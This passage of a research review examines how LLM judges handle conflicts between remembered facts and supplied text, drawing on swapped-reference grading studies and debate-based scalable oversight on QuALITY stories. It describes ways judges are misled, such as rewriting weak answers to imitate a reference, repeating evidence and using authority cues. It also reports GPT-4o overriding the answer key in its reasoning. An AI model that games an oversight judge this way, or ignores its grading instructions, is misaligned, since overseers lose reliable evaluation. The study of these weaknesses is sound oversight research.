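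*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* found that models seldom kept a wrong remembered answer when a passage contradicted it. They did so in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Far more often, in about a fifth of cases on average, they gave a wrong answer that matched neither their memory nor the passage, so most of the failures were errors in reading the passage.

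In the few cases where the model kept its remembered answer, that answer often appeared in the document in another role. For example, one document reported that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé as a guest. The model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory, and it gave the same answer after reading the document. When Llama2-7B kept its answer, the document contained that answer 32% to 88% of the time, compared with 5% to 28% across all the conflicts. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias.

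To test whether mentioning the remembered answer caused the error, the researchers removed it from some documents and added it to others. Removing it made the models give that answer less often, by at most 1.8 percentage points, and did not generally make them more accurate. Adding it had a larger effect. The researchers placed the remembered answer after the document, under the words "Unrelated text", so a human reader would not take it as evidence. On one dataset, Llama2-7B then gave its remembered answer 12% of the time instead of 0.4%, and on a trivia dataset, Mixtral-8x7B's rate rose from 6% to 16%. Part of the increase may be copying, since the added answer came just before the question.

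This matters for debate because a debate transcript always contains both answers. The judge's options name them, and each debater argues for one. A judge that remembers Wellington's victory will therefore read Wellington's name many times before it votes.

Merely mentioning the remembered answer probably isn't enough to decide many verdicts, though. Xie and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the remembered answer was always in the prompt as an option, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 abandoned it more than 90% of the time when all the passages opposed it. They abandoned it much less often when a whole passage supported it. In a debate, one side's job is to supply such a passage, or at least an argument that serves as one.

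### Instructions about which source to use

None of these experiments shows whether a model fails to follow the text or doesn't interpret the task as requiring it to. Sun and colleagues addressed this in *Task Matters* by giving models the same conflicts with different instructions.

To identify each model's beliefs, they started with about 13,700 questions from existing datasets, each with at least two acceptable answers, and asked the model in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This filter removed many questions because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. It left only 177 questions for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

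Each remaining question came with passages at three levels of agreement. Take a model that believes that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars:

- An agreeing passage supports the boulders.
- A plausible contradicting passage supports another acceptable answer, such as the pull of Mars's gravity. These passages came from the original datasets and were not invented.
- An implausible contradicting passage supports an answer that breaks common knowledge or logic, such as a dance party. GPT-4o wrote these by editing the agreeing passages.

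The researchers then set five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question |
| Context only | Answer from the passage and ignore its own knowledge |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge |
| Memory and context | Report both its own answer and the passage's |
| Two passages | Read an agreeing and a contradicting passage and report both answers |

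Conflict made little difference to extraction, so the models could find the relevant sentence even when it contradicted what they remembered. A judge may therefore vote against a quotation without having overlooked it.

The context-only task most resembles judging what a novel says, and the models' own beliefs interfered with it. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones, even though it was told to use only the passage. Sun and colleagues describe this as the largest gap of any model, but their detailed results show gaps of about 36 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 46 for Qwen2.5-14B. They also report that every model did best with agreeing passages, but in a supplementary test, Mistral-7B got 45% correct with agreeing passages and 58% with plausible contradicting ones.

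The error was the opposite on the memory-only task, where plausible contradicting passages cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89% to 34%, while implausible ones cut it only to 72%. The model had consistently rejected the plausible answers when the researchers asked about them directly. The prompt let it list several choices, so some of the errors may be answers that named both possibilities.

The two tasks suggest that these models have trouble separating what they remember from what they read. GPT-5.2 lost accuracy on both the context-only task and the memory-only task, whereas a model with a fixed preference for memory would do badly on the first and well on the second. An instruction to trust only verified quotes should therefore help a debate judge, but it probably won't keep the judge's memory from affecting its decisions.

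Plausibility also had a less predictable effect than in ClashEval. With two passages in the prompt, all six models were better at reporting both answers when the contradicting passage was implausible, perhaps because an obvious contradiction is easier to notice.

### Repeating the evidence and explaining it

Debaters can repeat their evidence and explain why it should persuade. Sun and colleagues tested both techniques with the plausible contradicting passages. In one version, they added a rationale explaining why the passage's answer was correct and the model's own answer was not. In another, they repeated the passage until it was as long as the version with the rationale.

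Rationales made models follow the passage more, even when the task was to answer from memory. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% on the context-only task but fell from 26% to 4% on the memory-only task. Repetition improved accuracy on the context-only task about as much as a rationale did, or more, and reduced it less on the memory-only task.

Repeating the contradicting passage also reversed which answer the models more often left out when they should have reported both. In the two-passage task, the models gave only the remembered answer in 37% of errors and only the contradicting one in 23%. After the researchers repeated the contradicting passage, the figures were 15% and 48%.

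That is encouraging for a debater whose quotation contradicts the judge's memory, since it can repeat the surrender scene in every round. But the debater arguing for Wellington can repeat itself too, and these results don't suggest that repetition works only for the text-correct answer. The experiment gave only one side the extra space, whereas debates give both sides the same word limit.

### Why the results disagree

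By 2024, studies had reported some models that kept their trained answers most of the time and others that gave them up almost at once. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that researchers had compared three different situations. In the first, the model sees a single document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model's own answer can also affect its response, and how well it knows the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions determine which source the model should use.

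Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models on 450 questions. When a sentence that contradicted the model came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second test, the models first answered from memory and then read that a new source disagreed. Claude followed the same sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override in this test. Llama 4 Maverick followed the text on 85% of the most obscure third of the questions, but on only 54% of the best-known third. In a third test, the models followed the text nearly 100% of the time when told to answer from the document, but only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

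The earlier results fit the account reasonably well. Xie and colleagues' two contrary passages belong to the first regime, and their opposed passages belong to the second. A debate also belongs to the second, since one side argues for what the judge remembers. So does any experiment in which the judge states its belief before the debate and can see that statement when it votes. In that case, recording the belief might make the judge more likely to keep it.

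One reason for caution is that the second test differed from the first in two ways, because its prompt also mentioned the disagreement. Even in the first test, Llama 4 Maverick followed the passage less often on well-known facts (72%) than on obscure ones (95%), which the account doesn't predict. Some of the obscure questions may have involved no conflict, if the model never knew the answer. And Jeripity Venkata says the 2021 experiments found that models kept their answers 47% of the time, but Longpre and colleagues report maximums of 20% and 75% for their two training sets.

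Another explanation is that a passage can suppress recall without the model accepting its claims. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced EchoQA, a benchmark whose passages support, add to, contradict or are unrelated to the model's stored knowledge. Models neglected that knowledge even when the passage was irrelevant. With irrelevant passages and a neutral prompt, GPT-4o replied that it didn't know the answer to half of the questions. A prompt telling it to trust itself cut that share to 13%.

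Models may therefore follow a single passage at high rates partly because they tend to answer from whatever text they are given. In a debate, this tendency doesn't favour either side, because the transcript contains text for both. That may be why models that readily give up a remembered answer when shown only contrary evidence often return to it when shown both sides.

### Facts that change

Whether a model accepts a correction may also depend on how changeable the fact is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that context was less likely to persuade a model about facts that change, such as who holds an office. Of the measures the paper compares, changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor that context would fail to persuade, and a better one than popularity. If this holds generally,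 models resist new documents most on the subjects where their memory is most likely to be out of date.

Jeripity Venkata could not reproduce this result. After accounting for popularity, the study found no effect from how often editors had revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. However, the questions were mostly about directors, authors and genres, which seldom change, so an edit rarely means that the fact itself has changed.

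Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, examined what models write before they answer, comparing facts that had changed after the models' training with facts that had stayed the same. Models often mentioned the passage of time, unprompted, for the changed facts and almost never for the stable ones, but this seldom affected their final answers. Smaller models rarely detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but failed to act on it. Prompts that told the models to consider whether a fact might have changed led to more discussion of change but did not increase the number of correct answers.

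A judge's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how the judge reached its verdict. The judge may write that the novel departs from history and still vote for Wellington.

### Which factors predict the answer

In a large replication, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested how far the usual predictions hold. They told 31 open models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. Every model followed the text more when the bare statement was replaced with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, partly because small models often did not know the answer. Some could not name the author of any book in the test.

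Other patterns were weaker. Seventeen of the 31 models answered from memory more often when the country was better known, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not. Training a raw model to be an assistant reduced reliance on memory by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 21 points in one version of Ministral-3. One Pythia model followed the text 93% of the time, up from 29%, when an unrelated paragraph about plant cells was placed between the statement and the question, but the same change made Ministral-3 models follow the text less often, by up to 39 points.

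The wording of the question had the largest effect. In Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". Any figure for how strongly a model relies on memory therefore depends heavily on the prompt, including the figures for debate judges, whose prompts differ between experiments.

The table orders the factors roughly by how firmly the evidence supports them.

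| Factor | Effect on the answer | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about which source to use | Shift the answer towards the named source, but incompletely | Firm. Sun and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata all find it |
| Coherence of the contradicting passage | More coherent passages get more text-following | Firm. It held in all 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested |
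| Support for the remembered answer elsewhere in the prompt | Favours memory | Firm in direction, but the best measurements, by Xie and colleagues, come from 2023 models |
| Confidence in the remembered answer, or popularity of the subject | Favours memory | Fairly firm, with exceptions among recent models |
| Amount and repetition of evidence | Favours the side with more text | Fairly firm. Two research groups find it, with different methods |
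| Plausibility of the claim | Plausible claims get more text-following when the question is what is true | Fairly firm for single passages, mixed when the prompt contains both sides |
| Order of the passages | Large in some models, absent in others | Firm that it occurs, but the direction depends on the model |
| Wording of the question | Can reverse the result | One large study, on short factual prompts |
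| Model size | Larger models usually rely more on memory | Uncertain. Larger models also know more, and later training can outweigh size |
| How changeable the fact is | May favour memory | Disputed |

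## Grading experiments in which the reference answer contradicts the judge

A reference answer can contradict a judge with very little text, often a single name. Lee and colleagues tested whether judges still follow the reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

### Four gradings of each question

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (real search queries), PopQA (facts about named people, places and works) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change. They replaced each original reference answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote some candidate sentences to match the original reference and others to match the wrong one. The thirteen judges were three models from OpenAI, three from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family, including two "think" versions that reason at length before answering.

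Each question produces four gradings. Suppose the original reference for the Waterloo question is "Wellington" and the swapped reference is "Napoleon". The correct grade depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference. The table compares the correct grades with those from a judge that uses only its memory, and those from a judge that accepts a candidate only if both its memory and the reference support that candidate.

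| Reference | Candidate | Right grade | Grade from memory alone | Grade if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington | Wellington | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Wellington | Napoleon | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Napoleon | Napoleon | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Napoleon | Wellington | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

With the swapped reference, the judge that uses only memory is always wrong, and the judge that demands agreement is right half the time.

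Let N be the number of questions, and let a stand for the original reference (o) or the swapped one (s). Accuracy counts the verdicts on both candidates, and the main measure is the difference between the two accuracies:

ACCᵃ = (right verdicts under reference a) / 2N

RPAG = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ

RPAG stands for reference-polarity accuracy gap. A gap near zero means that the judge grades equally well with either reference.

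The size of the gap depends on how the researchers chose the wrong reference. A random swap replaces the correct answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person with another. When the question asked for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, the random swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap uses a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to look like a reasonable mistake, in this case Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

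### Judges that reject both answers

Random swaps on SciQ produced some of the largest drops. The last two columns of the table show how often each judge accepted each candidate when given the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the matching candidate | Accepts the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
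| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was near 50% because it rejected most candidates, not because it was guessing. It rejected about 86% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference and about as many of those that gave the original answer, much as a judge would if it required its memory and the reference to agree. Nearly all its errors were therefore rejections of candidates that matched the swapped reference. Qwen-3-30B showed the same pattern.

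Other judges failed differently. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the original answer more often than the one that matched the reference, so they came closer to grading from memory alone. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most candidates of both kinds, as though support from either memory or the reference were enough. GPT-5 made few errors, and in most of them it also accepted the original answer.

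The distinction matters for debate, where a judge has to pick one side and can't reject both. GPT-4o's grades on SciQ don't show which answer it would pick. On PopQA, it accepted the candidate that matched the reference 43% of the time and the original answer only 1.5% of the time, so it would probably have picked the reference. On SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B would more likely have picked the answer it remembered.

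### Wrong references and absurd ones

One random swap produced a reference answer that named Bing Russell, an actor, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A teacher who found that in an answer key would suspect a misprint. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow the reference whether or not it fits the judge's beliefs, and their standard prompt does define a correct answer as one that agrees with the "gold target".

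Random swaps mix two possible causes of error. A judge may favor the answer it remembers, or it may recognize that the reference can't be right. If a swap replaces Shere Khan with Bing Russell, for example, the judge could reject the reference without remembering the original answer. SciQ is probably most affected, because many of its answers are common nouns such as "volcanoes". These have no entity type to match, so a random swap could replace them with almost any scientific term.

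Plausible swaps separate the causes better than random swaps do, and they produced much smaller drops. GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ and accepted 60.5% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference. Qwen-3-30B-think fell from 99.2% to 95.7%, and GPT-5 from 99.4% to 98.1%. These figures are more relevant to debate than those for random swaps, because a novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo is unusual but makes sense.

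Some of the remaining error comes from lax grading. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the wrong candidate 31% of the time even when SciQ's original reference was in the prompt. With the plausible swapped reference, it accepted the candidate that contradicted the reference 59% of the time. Only the 28-point difference is evidence that memory influenced the verdict.

### Testing whether memory is the cause

To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues took questions where a judge's own answer disagreed with the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. They conclude that judges can follow the grading procedure reliably when the reference agrees with the judges' own answers.

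The result also counts against a simple version of their account, in which any contradiction between the reference and the judge is enough to disrupt grading. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge, so accuracy should have been clearly lower with that reference than with the judge's own answer. The two accuracies were nearly identical.

The most likely reason is that the judges' beliefs were weak. The judge presumably got most of these questions wrong, and models can often recognise a right answer that they failed to produce. In some cases, the judge's answer also barely differed from the reference. Asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the dataset had "separationism". The number of questions was also limited, with 118 to 453 per judge on NQ-Open and 20 to 110 on SciQ. A contradiction may therefore matter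 mainly when the judge is confident or the reference is implausible, as Bayes' rule would predict.

It is also unclear which beliefs the other swaps contradicted, because the paper describes its filtering rule in different ways. According to the main text, the researchers kept questions on which a judge's answer disagreed with the original reference. Taken literally, that would select the questions on which the judge did not hold the original belief. But according to a footnote and an appendix, they kept only swapped references that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

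The wording in the main text can't be right, because GPT-4o disagreed with the original reference on only 96 SciQ questions, while the random-swap test has 996. The appendix wording makes sense, though it describes the check only for plausible swaps. The check also doesn't require the judge to know the original answer. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original reference on 327 of 1,000 questions. If it rejected a swapped reference on one of those questions, it may have disbelieved the new answer without believing the original one. This is less of a problem on SciQ, where GPT-4o agreed with about 90% of the original references.

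Lee and colleagues also compared the effects of famous and obscure names. They replaced people's names in the references with names from PopQA, choosing the people with the most Wikipedia page views as famous and those with the fewest as obscure. In one swap, Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the answer to who played the Elephant Man in the film. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. The researchers suggest that familiar names have strong associations, which make the conflict more direct.

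That explanation does involve memory, but of facts about the wrong answer. A judge's memory contains enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out of a film released in 1980, but little that would rule out an unfamiliar name. The experiment therefore differs from the question-answering studies that varied how well known the subject of the question was.

The researchers also divided FreshQA's questions by how quickly their answers change. Judges followed the reference more often on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones. This is the reverse of the main result in question answering, where models were least likely to follow text about changeable facts. Judges may be less confident in their memory of facts that change often, but one set of 452 questions isn't enough to settle the disagreement between the two results.

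### Prompts that ask for reasoning or obedience

The researchers tried to close GPT-4o's accuracy gap with four changes to the prompt. In the "direct" version, they told the model to grade only by the reference and not to override it with outside knowledge. In another, they included examples of correct grading with swapped references. In the other two, they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one of these also used a majority vote over several attempts. The table shows the gap in percentage points for random and plausible swaps, where lower is better.

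| Swap and dataset | Standard | Direct | Graded examples | Step by step | Step by step, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, NQ-Open | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| Random, SciQ | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Random, PopQA | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Random, FreshQA | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| Plausible, NQ-Open | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
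| Plausible, SciQ | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| Plausible, PopQA | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Plausible, FreshQA | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction narrowed the gap in every row but never eliminated it. Examples narrowed it slightly for most random swaps but widened it for plausible ones. Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets but widened it for random swaps on three of them. PopQA was the exception, perhaps because its random swaps usually replaced one person's name with another's and so were less absurd.

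Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly after reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference in its written reasoning. For the Mowgli question, it wrote that the reference was wrong, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan. Because the cases were selected for the harm reasoning did, they illustrate how the error happens but not how often. They suggest that asking a judge to explain itself gives it a chance to assess the answer key as well as the candidate.

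As in question answering, the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points with an older template that other researchers published in 2023, compared with 48.7 points with the standard template.

### Does the problem shrink in better models?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as judges become more capable. Their results support this for increases in model size. On NQ-Open, the gap for random swaps was 23.7 points for Qwen-3-4B, 28.9 for Qwen-3-30B, and 33.4 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

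Training a model to reason can also narrow the gap. On SciQ, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 49.3 points, while the think version had a gap of 13.8. Size still helped among the think models, since the 4-billion-parameter version had a gap of 40.0 points. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points across all datasets and both kinds of swap, and it was zero for plausible swaps on PopQA. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion.

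It is less clear why reasoning helps these models when it made GPT-4o worse on the same dataset. Training a model to reason probably changes more than the length of its explanations, and may make it better at sticking to its task. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

Sun and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a small grading study within *Task Matters*. They had GPT-4o and two human annotators grade 50 free-text answers that another model had written from supplied passages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.90 between the two humans and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans.

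In one disagreement, the question was whether a person could treat a toothache at home without a dentist. The passage recommended sandpaper and drops of motor oil, and the reference answer was "Yes". The model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked its answer incorrect because the advice was wrong and dangerous. GPT-4o failed to grade by the reference, though the danger of the advice may have influenced the grade more than a remembered fact did.

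The study is too small to show how common such errors are, and some of the disagreements may not come from a knowledge conflict. The researchers chose the grading prompt that agreed best with the human annotators, so 0.79 may be a favourable figure. Sun and colleagues say the problem may be worse in GPT-5.2, but they infer this from the model's question-answering results and did not test it as a grader. GPT-5's results in the swapped-reference test suggest otherwise, at least for one-line references.

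### Judges that don't know the answer

A judge with a false belief is closer to the situation debate is meant for. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied this case without planting any beliefs. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts then graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each of them could answer itself.

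The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts when it had to choose the correct answer from a pair. A "self-written reference" is the judge's own earlier answer to the question, presented as the reference.

| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Self-written reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

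Without a reference, GPT-4o graded well mainly on the questions it could answer. With a correct reference, it graded the other questions nearly as well. Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, improved even more. Its grading score on the questions it had answered wrongly rose from −0.08, slightly worse than chance, to 0.75.

This is more encouraging for debate than the SciQ figures. The expert's reference contradicted the judge's answer, and the judge usually used it well. However, the judges may not have been confident in their wrong answers, since many of the questions needed calculation and a failed calculation isn't the same as a false memory. The experts also supplied complete solutions, which give a judge more reason to change its answer than a name alone.

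When GPT-4o had the question wrong, putting its own wrong answer in the prompt as the reference lowered agreement from 0.30 to 0.16. The other judges' scores fell slightly or stayed level, and each of these small changes is uncertain on its own. A debater who argues for what the judge mistakenly believes might do similar damage, although the prompt here presented the mistake as an answer key, and in a debate the opponent would dispute it.

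Krumdick and colleagues also edited the experts' references to make them wrong. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the right reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. With wrong references, the judges erred mostly by rejecting correct answers.

Here a false reference misled the judges, whereas in *Judging Against the Reference* they trusted their memory over it. A judge that accepts an answer only when it matches both the reference and the judge's memory would produce both of these seemingly opposite results. It would reject a correct answer for contradicting the false reference, and reject an answer that matches the false reference for contradicting its memory. Krumdick and colleagues had few answers of the second kind to grade, because a candidate would have had to make the same mistake as the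 edited reference.

Judges occasionally overruled a wrong reference and graded the answer correctly, but most verdicts that looked like this were simple errors, such as claiming that the reference and answer agreed when they didn't. Overruling can still be useful because real answer keys contain mistakes. Of the 40 questions the researchers took from the existing benchmark, 15 had a reference, written by GPT-4, that was wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

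### Relying too much on the reference

A judge that always follows the reference has a different weakness. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a poor answer could win by resembling the reference. For 1,056 pairs of responses to everyday tasks, they had a model rewrite the weaker response to share features with the reference without changing the response's meaning.

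Adding a reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0% on the original pairs but lowered it from 59.7% to 58.1% on the altered pairs. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell more on the altered pairs, from 64.3% to 59.8%.

Rewriting the responses accounted for most of DeepSeek-V3's drop in accuracy. Without any reference, its accuracy was almost 10 points lower on the altered pairs than on the originals, perhaps because some of the rewritten responses really were better. Adding the reference lowered its accuracy by less than two more points.

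A second test used 400 harder items in mathematics, creative writing and role-play. The researchers made responses imitate the reference's particular solution or storyline. In creative writing, scores rose substantially in 53% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 44% for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 8% and 7% without the imitation.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models depend more heavily on supplied material. That would fit the swapped-reference results, where reasoning judges accepted nearly every candidate that matched the reference they were given. Such dependence helps keep a judge's memory from overriding the reference, but it also makes the judge more vulnerable to answers that merely imitate the reference. The evidence for a general difference between reasoning and other models is moderate, since the other two reasoning models lost only about one point each on the first set of altered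 pairs.

The newest judge in the swapped-reference test was the August 2025 version of GPT-5. More recent evidence, from experiments with different designs, suggests that judges now defer to references quite readily. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested judges, including models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, on 26 answers that human annotators considered true but that the dataset's references did not cover. The judges' average scores for these answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.34 when they had only the references and from 0.65 to 0.78 when they had retrieved facts.

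The low scores suggest that the judges did not use relevant knowledge to mark a true answer correct when the reference contradicted it. They may also have lacked that knowledge, which the researchers did not measure. In a larger count with the same pattern, grading by reference wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

Judges with access to more evidence may still be influenced by the prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that confirmation bias persists in judges that can use tools to investigate, though the bias is towards a hypothesis in the prompt rather than a remembered answer. The paper also surveys work in which judges raised their scores for answers that appealed to authority, even after a warning, and moved their scores towards one they had been shown. Calling an answer a "gold target" may be a similar authority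 cue, which a quotation in a debate would lack.

### From an answer key to a debate

In both grading and debate, a judge's memory can conflict with the text it is shown. The swapped-reference test isolates this conflict unusually well, because matching a sentence to a name requires little reading skill. When GPT-4o rejects "Napoleon won" even though the reference answer is "Napoleon", a missed passage or a badly chosen quotation is unlikely to be the cause.

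In these grading experiments, nobody argued for the original answer, told the judge that the reference was a misprint, or supplied evidence for what the judge remembered. Xie and colleagues found that models returned to their remembered answers much more often when a passage supported those answers. A judge that follows "Napoleon" as a reference might therefore still choose Wellington if shown an argument for him. GPT-5's 95.3% on SciQ doesn't show that it would keep following the reference if shown such an argument.

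In a debate, the debater whose answer matches the text can quote a coherent scene, explain it and answer objections, whereas the judge in the grading test sees an unexplained name that may make no sense. The low scores with random swaps may therefore exaggerate how strongly the same judges would favor their memory over the text in a debate about a novel. The plausible swaps are a better guide, but they still give the judge no reason to accept the new answer.

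The instruction to defer also differs, because the judge isn't told that a verified quote decides the verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* covers only question answering, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that its findings extend to tasks such as fact verification.

Choosing between two answers using a longer text is hard even without a planted conflict. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which contains 2,000 pairs of responses to questions and summarisation requests, each pair with a source text. The judge must apply four criteria in order: prefer a justified refusal to an invented answer, then the response more faithful to the text, then the more complete one, then the more concise one. In one pair, both responses correctly named the team with the first pick in the 2015 basketball draft, but one added a claim about 2018 that the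 text did not support.

OpenAI's o1 did best, consistently choosing the better response in 55.3% of pairs. Xu and colleagues did not design the benchmark around what judges remember, and it also asks them to judge completeness and style, which a debate over a factual question would not require. Still, some debate verdicts that go against the text may come from the same difficulty rather than from memory.

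## Debates over a text the judge cannot read

In the grading experiments, the judge had a text that contradicted its memory, but nobody argued about it. In hidden-text debates, two debaters argue at length about what a text says, but the researchers chose texts that the judge would not remember, so that it would have to rely on the debate. The results are mostly encouraging for debate, but they reveal little about knowledge conflicts, which the researchers were trying to avoid.

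### Stories that few people have read

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long documents. The debate researchers mainly used its science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain texts. The stories are about 7,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s. Khan and colleagues chose them to keep real-world knowledge from influencing the judges, and thought their human judges were unlikely to have read them.

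*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reproduces a debate about why the family in one story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other says they hope to make money. A judge that has never seen the story cannot remember anything about this family, whereas most judges would remember something about a famous event such as the Battle of Waterloo.

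The researchers also kept only hard questions, which most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but those with unlimited time got right. QuALITY offers four answers per question, and most of the debate studies kept the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong answer that careful readers most often chose as the most tempting. This keeps the debates competitive, because a tempting wrong answer usually has some quotations in its favour. It also affects how to interpret the scores judges get without the text.

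### What the debates found

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them undergraduates on the debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their recorded priors were between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%, which is direct evidence that they began with almost no opinion. Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation because they could not test whether debate holds up against strong existing views or confirmation bias.

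When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for humans.

Khan and colleagues got better results from model debaters by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no text. A judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no text and having all of it. Human judges scored 88% after a debate and 60% with no text. The human no-text score comes from a separate set of only 24 questions, so a few that were easy to guess could account for most of the difference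 from 50%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, three of which hid an article from the judge. On those three tasks taken together, debate beat the no-text baseline for every judge except the weakest, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. Every judge did best when it could read the article. Results were mixed on the other six tasks, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

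Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate by having it argue against copies of itself and rewarding it for convincing the judge. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on the human verdicts from the two earlier QuALITY studies. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the debaters never learned which answers were correct. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training.

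| Study and judge | No text | Consultancy | Debate | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges and debaters | – | 74% | 84% | – |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues, trained model judge | – | 68% | 77% | – |

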